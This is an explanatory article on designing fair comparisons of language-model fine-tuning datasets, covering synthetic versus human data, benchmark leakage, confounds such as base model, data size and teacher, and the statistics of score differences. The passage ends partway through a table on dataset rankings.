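# Comparing fine-tuning on synthetic and public instruction data: telling better data from benchmark leakage

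## What is being compared, and what can raise a score

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of general text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model further on example prompts, each paired with the response it should give.

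One such example might have the prompt "Rewrite in the past tense: The committee meets on Fridays" and the response "The committee met on Fridays." The model processes both, but only the response counts towards the training signal. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, in a form equivalent to this:

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

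Here tⱼ is the j-th token (a word or word piece) in the combined prompt and response, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on the tokens before it. The value mⱼ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. So the loss falls when the model gives the desired response a higher probability, and the prompt affects the loss only as context.

A developer with two candidate datasets will usually fine-tune the same base model on each and compare the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an agreed scoring method. Suppose one dataset leads to 64% on an arithmetic benchmark and the other to 60%, a gap of 4 percentage points (pp). The higher-scoring dataset may be better, but it may also contain the benchmark's questions or something close to them. The developer can't tell from the scores alone what caused the gap.

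### How people and models write instruction data

The early large collections recycled existing research data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned 62 public datasets into instructions for a model they called FLAN. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, so that a labelled film review, for example, became a request to judge whether the review was positive. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a review. Several of the datasets also serve as benchmarks, so training on them could inflate the scores. The researchers therefore sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and before testing on one cluster they trained a separate model without it.

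Other projects had people write prompts and answers from scratch. The software company Databricks used its own staff for a dataset called Dolly. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), close to 5,000 employees produced about 15,000 pairs without using ChatGPT, and management made a game of submitting examples and improving colleagues' examples. OpenAssistant relied on more than 13,500 volunteers. Some wrote opening prompts, others replied as the assistant, and others ranked the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which 8,576, or about 5%, are synthetic.

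In a synthetic instruction dataset, a language model wrote the prompts, the responses or both. The model that writes the responses, and often the prompts too, is called the teacher model. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started with 175 handwritten tasks. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it generate new ones and then complete them. They discarded any new instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one, which left 52,445. One of the researchers checked 200 of these, each with one worked example, and found that the instruction, input and output were all valid in only 54% of cases. Stanford researchers used the same method with a newer OpenAI model to create the Alpaca dataset in 2023.

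Evol-Instruct makes existing prompts harder. *WizardLM* (2023) describes four rounds in which ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and sometimes invented a rarer prompt in the same field. ChatGPT also wrote the answers. The process produced 250,000 instructions.

Magpie needs no starting prompts. A chat model's input format places fixed formatting just before each user message. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct only that formatting, and the model generated a plausible user message. They then sent the message back as an ordinary prompt and collected the answer, gathering 4 million pairs. Somewhat surprisingly, the method works even on models whose fine-tuning left prompts out of the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models keep an implicit memory of the kinds of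 instructions in their training data. If so, a synthetic prompt may partly reflect the teacher's private training set.

The newest of these methods trains a model on the reasoning behind each answer as well as the answer itself. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before it answers. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) represents each training example as a query, an answer and a trace from a large reasoning model, the teacher. Researchers then fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce the teacher's output, which is called distillation. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1.2 million such examples in mathematics, code and science, with QwQ-32B as the teacher.

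### "Synthetic" and "public" answer different questions

A dataset is synthetic if a model wrote it and public if its owner released it. In a comparison, a public instruction dataset is any openly released collection used as a reference point, whether people or models wrote it.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Openly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | People, as templates around existing data | Taken from the existing data | Yes |
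| Dolly | People | People | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | Almost all people | Almost all people | Yes |
| ShareGPT | Users of chatbots | Chatbots, chiefly ChatGPT | As a reconstructed copy |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, rewriting Alpaca | ChatGPT | Yes |
| Magpie | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct | Yes |
| OpenThoughts3 | People and models | QwQ-32B | Yes |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT data | People | People | No |

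Whether instruction data is public is separate from whether people wrote it. People wrote the data in the InstructGPT row, but OpenAI did not release it, while most of the released sets were written at least partly by a model. Kilcher and colleagues had already noted in April 2023 that most openly accessible datasets were synthetic.

Some public datasets are also synthetic, which affects how a result should be read. Xu and colleagues compare Magpie with seven "other public instruction datasets", but these include Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, which they elsewhere class as synthetic. A win over those two shows that one way of generating data beats another, but not whether models write better examples than people do. *WizardLM* reports that evolved instructions are superior to "human-created" ones from ShareGPT. ChatGPT wrote the responses to both, so the experiment is evidence about who should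 write the prompts but not about who should write the responses.

A study therefore has to say what it is comparing. A company deciding whether to hire annotators needs a comparison of human and model responses, to the same prompts if possible. A company deciding whether to generate a new dataset needs to know whether it would be better than the best one it can already download, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether people or models wrote the existing one.

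### What developers use in 2026

FLAN, Dolly, Alpaca and the original Evol-Instruct are mostly no longer used, although parts of them remain in later collections. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of the SFT mix for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The mix has about 2.1 million examples. OpenAssistant supplies 7,132 of them, or roughly one in 300, and WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, supplies 302,406. Another 99,268 are science examples derived from the OpenThoughts project.

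Work from 2026 uses the same kind of material. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's instruction data unchanged and adds traces generated by GPT-4.1 for a version that reasons before answering. NVIDIA released a new collection of post-training datasets with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) samples 200,000 conversations from three earlier NVIDIA sets: 100,000 synthetic chat dialogues, 50,000 multiple-choice science questions and 50,000 exercises in fixing software. Post-training, the stage that includes SFT and any reinforcement learning after it, now gets much of the credit for progress in reasoning models. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 150 studies and system reports and concludes that the reasoning data often decides whether this stage succeeds.

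So the practical choice in 2026 is often between two partly synthetic mixtures, which may well share sources, and rarely between purely human-written and purely machine-written data.

### Explanations for a higher score

Ideally, the 4 pp gap on the arithmetic benchmark would mean that the model became more capable and can now solve problems it could not solve before, however they are worded. At least five other things could produce the same gap.

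**The model learned the format.** In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks, measuring overlap with the reference answer. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored 6.8. It usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. After fine-tuning on instructions it had generated itself, it scored 39.9. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned much about the world from its own output, so most of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training tasks, which are different from its test tasks, raised the score to 49.5, and the researchers attributed that advantage to similar instruction style and formatting.

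**Benchmark leakage**, also called contamination, means that test questions, or items equivalent to them, reached the training data, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, describe a route that matters especially for synthetic data: a teacher model trained on a benchmark can pass the contamination on to models that learn from it. A leaked question is also worse in an SFT dataset than on a web page, because SFT examples include a response.

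**One dataset was larger, or had a stronger teacher.** These are real advantages, but they may have nothing to do with the method under test. If Evol-Instruct data with ChatGPT's answers beats Alpaca data with an older model's answers, the newer teacher might explain the whole difference. *WizardLM* controlled for this by replacing Alpaca's responses with ChatGPT's. It also cut its own 250,000 examples to 70,000 to match the size of the ShareGPT set.

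**The judge favours one dataset's style.** Many benchmarks for open-ended requests use a judge model, a language model that grades or ranks other models' answers. For the *Camels* study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter Llama model on different datasets. With GPT-4 as judge, the version trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, and the version trained on FLAN won 3.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, the FLAN version scored slightly higher, at 50.6% to 49.3%. ShareGPT's responses are on average more than ten times as long as FLAN's, and the researchers found that GPT-4's preferences closely tracked the number of distinct tokens a model produced. Some of the 67-percentage-point gap in win rate surely reflects better answers to open-ended requests and some reflects length, but the win rate doesn't show how much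 comes from each.

**The difference may be due to chance.** In the human evaluation for *WizardLM*, the model's win rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of the ShareGPT-trained model on a test set of 80 prompts. That is about three prompts, and a different set of 80 might easily have erased the lead.

Several of these can occur in the same experiment, and some raise the score while others lower it. A dataset might improve the model a little and contain a few benchmark questions, but lose a point or two because the grader gives short answers lower scores.

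### Three degrees of overlap

Leakage is a matter of degree. Suppose the arithmetic benchmark contains this question: "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells three quarters of them. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 12. A training dataset could come close to this question in three ways.

| Training item | Relation to the test question |
|---|---|
| "QUESTION: A baker makes 48 rolls and sells three quarters of them. How many rolls are left?" | Exact duplicate: the same words, apart from formatting |
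| "A theatre has 48 seats and 75% of them are taken. How many people can still get a seat?" | Semantic duplicate: the same problem in different words |
| "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. How many minutes does the journey take?" | Task familiarity: practice with the kind of question, but a different problem |

The definitions of duplicates come from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). An exact duplicate contains a test question word for word, up to formatting. A semantic duplicate shares the logical core of a test question, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. One of the paper's examples from real training data is a commented piece of code that turns lists within lists into a single list. A programming benchmark asks for exactly that function, but the two programs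 use different variable names and methods, so a search for matching strings would probably miss the match.

Older definitions do not fit such a pair well. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) first defines contamination as the training set and the test set sharing at least one item. Read literally, this definition covers the baker's rolls but not the theatre seats. The survey also lists broader kinds of contamination, such as altered copies of test items, but it does not count gains from a prior understanding of the task as contamination.

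The line between a semantic duplicate and ordinary practice is blurry. A training problem about a baker who makes 60 rolls and sells two thirds has different numbers and a different answer from the test problem, but a model that has learned to solve one can apply the same solution to the other. Spiesberger and colleagues count training items as semantic duplicates if they pose a more general problem with the same solution method, and they note that other definitions exclude such items. Two researchers could search the same dataset and report quite different amounts of leakage just because their definitions differ.

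Training data can also be designed to make a model familiar with a benchmark's task. In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) chose mathematics examples from a large pool by their resemblance to the training questions of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. For code, they matched examples to the prompts of HumanEval, a set of programming problems with no separate training portion, so the selection relied on the test's own prompts. They did filter the data for near-copies. After fine-tuning on the full collection, the base model Mistral-7B rose from 14.0% to 59.8% on HumanEval, but we can't tell from that result alone how much of the rise would appear on a programming test that hadn't been used to select the data. The 50,000 science questions in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* are "GPQA-style", after a well-known benchmark of hard science questions. Researchers disagree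 about whether this sort of practice counts as a real gain, but it clearly differs from having seen the test questions.

### What "better data" should mean

People often judge data by looking at it: are the prompts varied, are the answers correct? *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares more than 120 post-training datasets under fixed settings, takes a stricter line and holds that data has value only insofar as it improves a model's capabilities. That is sensible, but the project measures capabilities with 22 existing benchmarks, and a leaked test question would count as value by that measure. (The project itself found benchmarks inside some of the datasets.)

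When choosing between datasets, a gain should count as data quality only if it also carries over to tests that could not have influenced the data. Such a test might be newer than the dataset and every model used to generate it. Failing that, it should at least measure the same skill with questions and a format that the dataset's builders did not target.

Guha and colleagues partly did this. They held back several benchmarks while making more than 1,000 experimental choices about their data, and looked at them only at the end. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition that they did consult during development, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.0%, against 51.3% for a model of similar size from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the 2025 competition, which they had held back, the scores were 53.3% and 38.0%. The lead shrank only from 17.7 to 15.3 percentage points, so tuning to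 the visible benchmarks cannot explain much of it. The result is weaker evidence about leakage, because the 2025 competition took place in February, before the dataset came out in June. It also doesn't show which feature of the data was responsible, because the two models also differ in their starting point, their teacher and the number of examples they trained on.

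## How to design the comparison: base model, data size, teacher and chance

Guha and colleagues' comparison with DeepSeek's model changed several things at once. To judge how good a dataset is, researchers need training runs that differ in the data and in as little else as possible. They can't isolate the data perfectly, because some of its properties change the training itself. Longer responses, for instance, give the model more tokens to learn from.

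### Base model

Every fine-tuning run should start from the same checkpoint (saved copy of the base model), because the effects of pretraining persist after fine-tuning. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on real text mixed with synthetic text of varying diversity, then fine-tuned them all on the same blend of Alpaca and FLAN data. Models pretrained on more diverse text tended to score higher after fine-tuning, and the effect was larger than before fine-tuning.

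Comparisons between released models often break this rule. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, identify the starting points of several open reasoning models. The model s1.1-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics. The gap between their scores therefore reflects their different starting points as well as their different datasets.

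One base model is not enough, because the benchmark may have been in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on a dataset that teaches only the answer format could then bring out answers the model memorized in pretraining, and the gain would look like learning. The second base model should come from a different family, with a different developer and different pretraining data. It may be contaminated too, but probably not with the same questions to the same degree.

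The choice of base model can also reverse a result for reasons unrelated to leakage. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four base models on human-written prompts with synthetic responses, and also on a version of Magpie. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. On Qwen-2.5-7B the human prompts won by 7.10 to 5.61, and on OLMo-2 13B they lost by 6.49 to 6.85. A researcher with only one of these models would have reported either a large win or a modest loss. (The OLMo result has a likely explanation. This version of Magpie contained conversations of several turns and the human-prompt dataset didn't, and on the first turn alone the human prompts led by 7.50 to 7.16.)

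At least one of the base models should be unrelated to the teacher. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* that base models tended to learn more from teachers in their own family. Gemma-2-2B did best with responses from its own chat version, ahead of much larger teachers. So if a Llama model generated the synthetic data and the only base model is another Llama, some of the gain may not carry over to models from other families.

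### Data size

Suppose datasets A and B each have 100,000 responses. Each response is 200 tokens long in A and 1,500 in B, so A contains 20 million response tokens and B contains 150 million. A researcher could match them in at least four ways. In the table, prompts are 100 tokens long and each training step, or update of the model, uses 128 examples.

| What the researcher makes equal | Examples from A | Examples from B | What stays unequal |
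|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100,000, seen once | 100,000, seen once | B supplies 7.5 times as many response tokens |
| Response tokens | 100,000, seen once | 13,333, seen once | A covers 7.5 times as many prompts and gets 7.5 times as many steps |
| Training steps, using the 13,333-example subset of B | 100,000, seen once | 13,333, seen 7.5 times | B repeats its examples, and the model again processes far more of its tokens |
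| Training compute | 100,000, seen once | 18,750, seen once | B supplies 40% more response tokens, and A covers five times as many prompts |

The compute row differs from the response-token row because the model also processes the prompts. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard estimate of 6N arithmetic operations per training token and 2N per token for running a model, where N is its number of parameters. By that estimate, training a 7-billion-parameter model on B's responses takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Having a 70-billion-parameter teacher write them takes about 2 × 10¹⁹, over three times as many. A company deciding whether to generate B should count that compute, but a company that can download B for free needn't.

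The oldest way to match datasets by size is to count examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes cutting FLAN from over 15 million examples to 80,000 "for conducting a fair comparison" with the much smaller ShareGPT and Self-Instruct sets. But ShareGPT's responses are far longer than FLAN's, so the token counts still differed greatly. *OmniEdu* (2026), which presents a family of open models for teaching, measures the size of its training data in response tokens because a long tutoring dialogue can contain ten times as many as a short hint. Its 60,951 education examples came to about 12 million tokens.

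Even when two datasets get the same number of training steps, the results can depend heavily on how often each example is repeated. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo3-7B up to 51,200 updates on long reasoning traces, one example at a time. With 400 examples seen 128 times each, the model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on three difficult tests than with 51,200 examples seen once. Part of the reason is that models trained for a single epoch, or pass through the data, finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Too much repetition can also hurt performance. At the same number of updates, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.1% after eight epochs and 12.4% after 128. Using two epochs for every dataset could therefore undertrain the model on a small human-written dataset and make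 a large synthetic one look better than it is.

None of the four rules is correct in general, so I would not trust a comparison at a single size. For example, in the same study, Kopiczko and colleagues also trained on mathematics solutions from a weak teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a stronger one with 8 billion, and measured the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts. With 6,400 updates, the teachers looked tied, with best results of 54.0% for the weak one and 55.0% for the strong one. With 25,600 updates, the best results were 49.5% and 66.6%.

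Rankings can even reverse with data size. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared methods for picking the best examples from a larger dataset, and the method that did best on Dolly with 5,000 examples did worst with 10,000. Ivison and colleagues found that four of seven such methods did worse when selecting from 5.8 million examples than from 200,000.

A better plan is to draw random subsets of each dataset at, say, 6,250, 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples, with each subset contained in the next, and train a separate model on each. The researcher then plots the scores against the number of examples and, separately, against the number of response tokens. If one dataset scores higher at every size on both plots, its advantage is unlikely to come from size. If B scores higher at equal numbers of examples but A scores higher at equal numbers of tokens, the better choice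 depends on whether prompts or training compute are scarcer.

*Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) trains for one epoch at every data size and notes that its data-size curves therefore mix the effect of more data with that of more updates. An extra run that repeats the smallest subset for as many updates as the largest one gets would help separate the two.

### Teacher

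A typical comparison of "human" with "synthetic" data changes the writer of the prompts and the writer of the responses at the same time. A crossed design separates them by having people and the same teacher answer both sets of prompts. The benchmark scores here are invented:

| | People write the responses | The teacher writes the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 52% | 60% |
| Synthetic prompts | 50% | 64% |

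In the full table, replacing people's responses to human prompts with the teacher's adds 8 pp. Switching to synthetic prompts adds another 4 pp when the teacher answers, but subtracts 2 pp when people do. The effect of synthetic prompts in this example therefore depends on who writes the responses. A study that ran only the all-human and all-synthetic versions would find a 12 pp advantage for synthetic data, but its two results would not show this dependence, and a reader might wrongly conclude that models write better prompts.

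Ma and colleagues ran much of this design. They took human prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and generated new responses with other teacher models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 on MT-Bench when fine-tuned on the conversations with their original responses, using the best response where there were several, and 6.82 when fine-tuned with responses from Llama-3.1-405B.

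They also held the teacher and the number of examples fixed and changed the source of the prompts. With 49,052 examples and Llama-3.1-405B as teacher, human prompts scored 6.20 and Magpie's synthetic prompts 5.61. With 200,000 examples and a Gemma teacher, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. In these runs, newer responses raised the score about four times as much as human prompts did.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gaps of 0.6 to 0.7 points solely to the prompts, which is a little too strong. They kept the 49,052 examples with the highest quality scores out of about 453,000, so the selection may explain part of the lead. A random subset would have made a cleaner comparison. Size mattered about as much as the prompts did. The human-prompt set scored 6.20 with 49,052 examples, 6.54 with 300,000 and 6.82 in full. People wrote none of the responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company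 should hire annotators to write answers.

Filling in the missing column is expensive, but it doesn't require the whole dataset. People and the teacher model could each answer the same few thousand prompts from each source. Databricks' staff wrote more than that for Dolly, so a mid-sized company could afford it.

It might be tempting to save money by using different teachers and allowing for how strong each one is. The evidence is against it. Xu and colleagues had 20 teachers answer the same 100,000 prompts and fine-tuned five base models on the results. Within a family, the larger teacher was often the worse one. In a further test with a mixed set of prompts and a 4-billion-parameter base model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 produced an average score of 14.9 and the 27-billion-parameter version 13.2. GPT-4, a far more famous model than either, managed 5.7. (The researchers suspect that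 GPT-4's shorter responses appealed less to the judge model, so the ranking may partly reflect the grading.)

"The same teacher" should also mean the same instructions, the same filtering and the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the teacher's word choices are. Xu and colleagues found that a higher temperature gave better training data. Even with these settings fixed, a teacher may write longer answers to one set of prompts than to the other, so a study should report the number of response tokens in every cell. Each cell can also have a second version with any benchmark overlap removed.

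### Training and test settings

Hyperparameters are the training settings that the developer chooses, such as the number of epochs and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. One approach is to use the same settings for every dataset. *OpenDataArena* does this for each of its three base models, so that only the dataset varies. This approach needs just one run per dataset and model, and it prevents developers from tuning the settings more carefully for their own dataset than for a rival's.

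But fixed settings can suit one dataset better than another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, pretrained a small model on a web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one common learning rate the original was better, both in its prediction of unseen text and on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate the stricter version was. Their explanation starts from the change in validation loss, the loss on held-out text, after a single update:

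Δℓ ≈ −η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, v is the corresponding direction for the validation loss, and H describes how sharply the validation loss curves. The first term helps when the training data pushes the model in a direction that also improves its predictions on the held-out text. The second term, when positive, is the increase in validation loss from overshooting. It grows with the square of η, so a dataset with a better direction than another can do better at a low learning rate but worse at a higher one.

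Wang and colleagues conclude that datasets should be judged by their results after training is tuned for each one. Their pretraining experiments don't show how often rankings flip in SFT. Still, developers tune before they release a model, so they usually care about the tuned result. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) similarly argues that each fine-tuning method should be tuned under shared criteria that count the abilities a model loses as well as those it gains.

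A fair comparison gives each dataset the same tuning budget, with the same candidate settings and number of trials. The SFT runs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) use a modest grid of three learning rates and one or two epochs, for a total of six trials. If the best setting for either dataset is at the edge of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid for both. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a related study of image models, retunes the rival methods over five learning rates to check that their published settings weren't the only reason they were slow.

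Running six tuning trials for each combination of two datasets, five sizes and two base models takes 120 runs, before any repeats. Tuning only at the smallest and largest sizes and interpolating the settings for the three sizes in between would cut that to 60. A study that has only enough compute for fixed settings should at least try a second learning rate and report whether the ranking of the datasets holds.

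Whatever the budget, researchers should choose settings and checkpoints on a separate validation set, not the test set. Suppose a researcher tests six checkpoints on 500 questions and reports the best score. If each checkpoint's true accuracy is 60% and their errors are independent, that score will be almost 3 percentage points too high on average. In practice the checkpoints fail many of the same questions, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still favour whichever dataset had more checkpoints to choose from. Kopiczko and colleagues chose their learning rate by benchmark accuracy, but they did so on the run that saw 51,200 examples once. That run still did worse than the runs that repeated examples, so the choice probably didn't create the advantage they found for repetition.

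Test settings need the same care. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked a base model, before any fine-tuning, the same questions but varied the required answer format, such as plain text or a structured data field. Changing the format alone moved its accuracy on one science test by up to 70 percentage points. They also found that, on the grade-school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, correcting the limit on answer length turned a modest gain from fine-tuning into a large loss. A tight limit is a particular risk when one dataset has long responses, because a model that has learned to reason at length may reach the limit before it gives an answer.

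Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, and its score on the 2024 AIME competition varied by up to 8 percentage points. All the models in a comparison should therefore run on the same hardware and software, with a generous length limit and a grader that recognises equivalent answers. The best sampling temperature differs between models, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning it for each model and then keeping it fixed across tests. This is reasonable so long as the tuning uses validation questions.

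### Chance

Now suppose the researcher has done all this, and the models trained on A and B score 60% and 64% on a benchmark of 500 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar ones. The standard error then estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on the whole supply. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

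SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of about 2.2 pp for model A and 2.1 pp for model B. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.1²), or about 3.1 pp. A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, would run from about −2 to +10 pp. The data would be compatible with a large advantage for B or a small one for A.

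But both models answered the same questions, and that calculation throws the information away. Suppose the results were these:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 260 | 40 |
| Model A wrong | 60 | 140 |

The 400 questions on which the models agree don't favour either. B won 60 of the others and lost 40. With w wins and l losses, the paired standard error is

SE = √( [ (w + l)/n − ((w − l)/n)² ] / n ) = √( (0.20 − 0.0016) / 500 ) ≈ 2.0 pp

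The confidence interval is now about 0.1 to 7.9 pp, which barely excludes zero. An exact test is slightly less favourable. If each of the 100 disagreements were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. This is weak evidence that B is better. Pairing narrowed the interval because the two models mostly got the same questions right and wrong. If they had disagreed on 240 questions instead of 100, the paired standard error would also have been about 3.1 pp.

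These formulas don't account for leakage. They rely on the 500 questions being typical of the larger supply, and leaked questions aren't typical, because the model has seen them and not the others. If enough of the 500 are in the training data, a gap can be highly significant and still disappear on new questions.

A competition with 30 questions measures the difference far less precisely. Each question is worth 3.3 pp, so a 4 pp lead is roughly one extra correct answer. At the same accuracies, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 12.5 pp. With the same rate of disagreement as before, the paired standard error is about 8 pp, and the lead would have to reach about 16 pp for the interval to exclude zero.

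Models also usually answer with some randomness, so the same model can score differently on the same questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with the largest variation on competitions of 30 and 40 questions. In their final results, one small DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, but only 0.3 points on a 500-question mathematics test. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. When they retested the OpenRS models this way, they found no significant improvement over the starting model, although gains of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning had been reported.

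Answering each question several times removes only part of the variance (the square of the standard error). The rest comes from which questions are on the test, and only adding questions reduces it. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Using plausible values, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of 3 pp four times out of five. The 500-question comparison above would detect a true 4 pp gap only about half the time.

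The questions also have to be independent. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages, and a model that fails one in French will often fail it in German too. In one of Miller's calculations, treating each problem as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The same correction applies when a benchmark contains several rewritten versions of each question.

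#### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far compare two particular models, but the question was about two datasets. If the researcher trained on B again with the examples in a different order, the new model would score slightly differently. The researcher has to repeat the training to measure this variation, because retesting the same model doesn't measure it. Each training run needs a new random seed, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other random choices.

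There is little evidence on the size of this variation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one model five times, drawing new training documents from the same pool each time, and measured how often it preferred one programming style to another. The five results were within 6 percentage points of one another partway through training and within 4 at the end. These are rates of behaviour rather than benchmark scores, so they are only a rough guide. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for random data selection, drawing a new sample each time, but ran the other methods only once.

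If the true accuracy of models trained on A and B varies between runs with standard deviations s_A and s_B, and the researcher trains R models on each dataset, then roughly

SE² ≈ SE²(paired) + (s_A² + s_B²) / R

If both standard deviations are 1.5 pp, the standard error with one run per dataset rises from 2.0 to 2.9 pp. With five runs each it is about 2.2 pp, or somewhat less, because averaging over several models also makes the result on each question less noisy. Even 2.2 pp would give an interval from about −0.3 to 8.3 pp, which includes zero, so the lead that was barely significant before no longer is. Three runs per dataset seems a sensible minimum, with more when the gap is small.

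#### Many benchmarks, many chances

A researcher who tests on enough benchmarks will find one on which the new dataset wins, even if it is no better overall. *OpenDataArena* uses 22 benchmarks. If they were independent and two datasets were equally good, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be about 68%. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, which lowers the figure but doesn't eliminate the problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 22 benchmarks, the threshold for each falls to about 0.2%, which makes small real gains easy to miss.

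It is usually better to name one main benchmark or average before training and treat all other results as exploratory. The choice can change how a method ranks. Diddee and Ippolito found that choosing training examples at random looked like the worst method on MMLU alone, but was competitive when they averaged over more tests. Naming the benchmark early also stops researchers from deciding, after a surprising win on one test, that it measured the skill that mattered.

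## What head-to-head comparisons have found

A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published the largest head-to-head study, *OpenDataArena*, in December 2025. It compares more than 120 datasets on 22 benchmarks covering general ability, mathematics, code and reasoning. The team fine-tuned three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) on one dataset at a time, in more than 600 training runs.

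The training settings were slightly less uniform than the team's description suggests. The team trained on every dataset for three epochs, but used one recipe for ordinary datasets and another for datasets of long reasoning traces. On Qwen2.5, the reasoning datasets had a learning rate ten times as high and a limit of 32,768 tokens per example instead of 4,096. The longer limit is sensible, because the shorter one would cut off most of a long trace. But comparing a reasoning dataset with an ordinary one also means comparing two training recipes.

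The team did not match the datasets by size or teacher, and sizes ranged from about 800 to 1.25 million examples. If they trained all three models on every dataset, the 600 runs average fewer than two per combination of model and dataset, which is too few to measure how much scores vary between repeated runs.

### Rankings on different base models

The team ranked 23 of the datasets on both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.902 in mathematics, 0.354 in science, 0.281 in code and −0.323 on general tasks. Some of the individual ranks moved a long way:

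| Dataset | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | Mathematics, Qwen3 | General tasks, Qwen2.5 | General tasks, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking (mathematics part) | 1 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Light-R1 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
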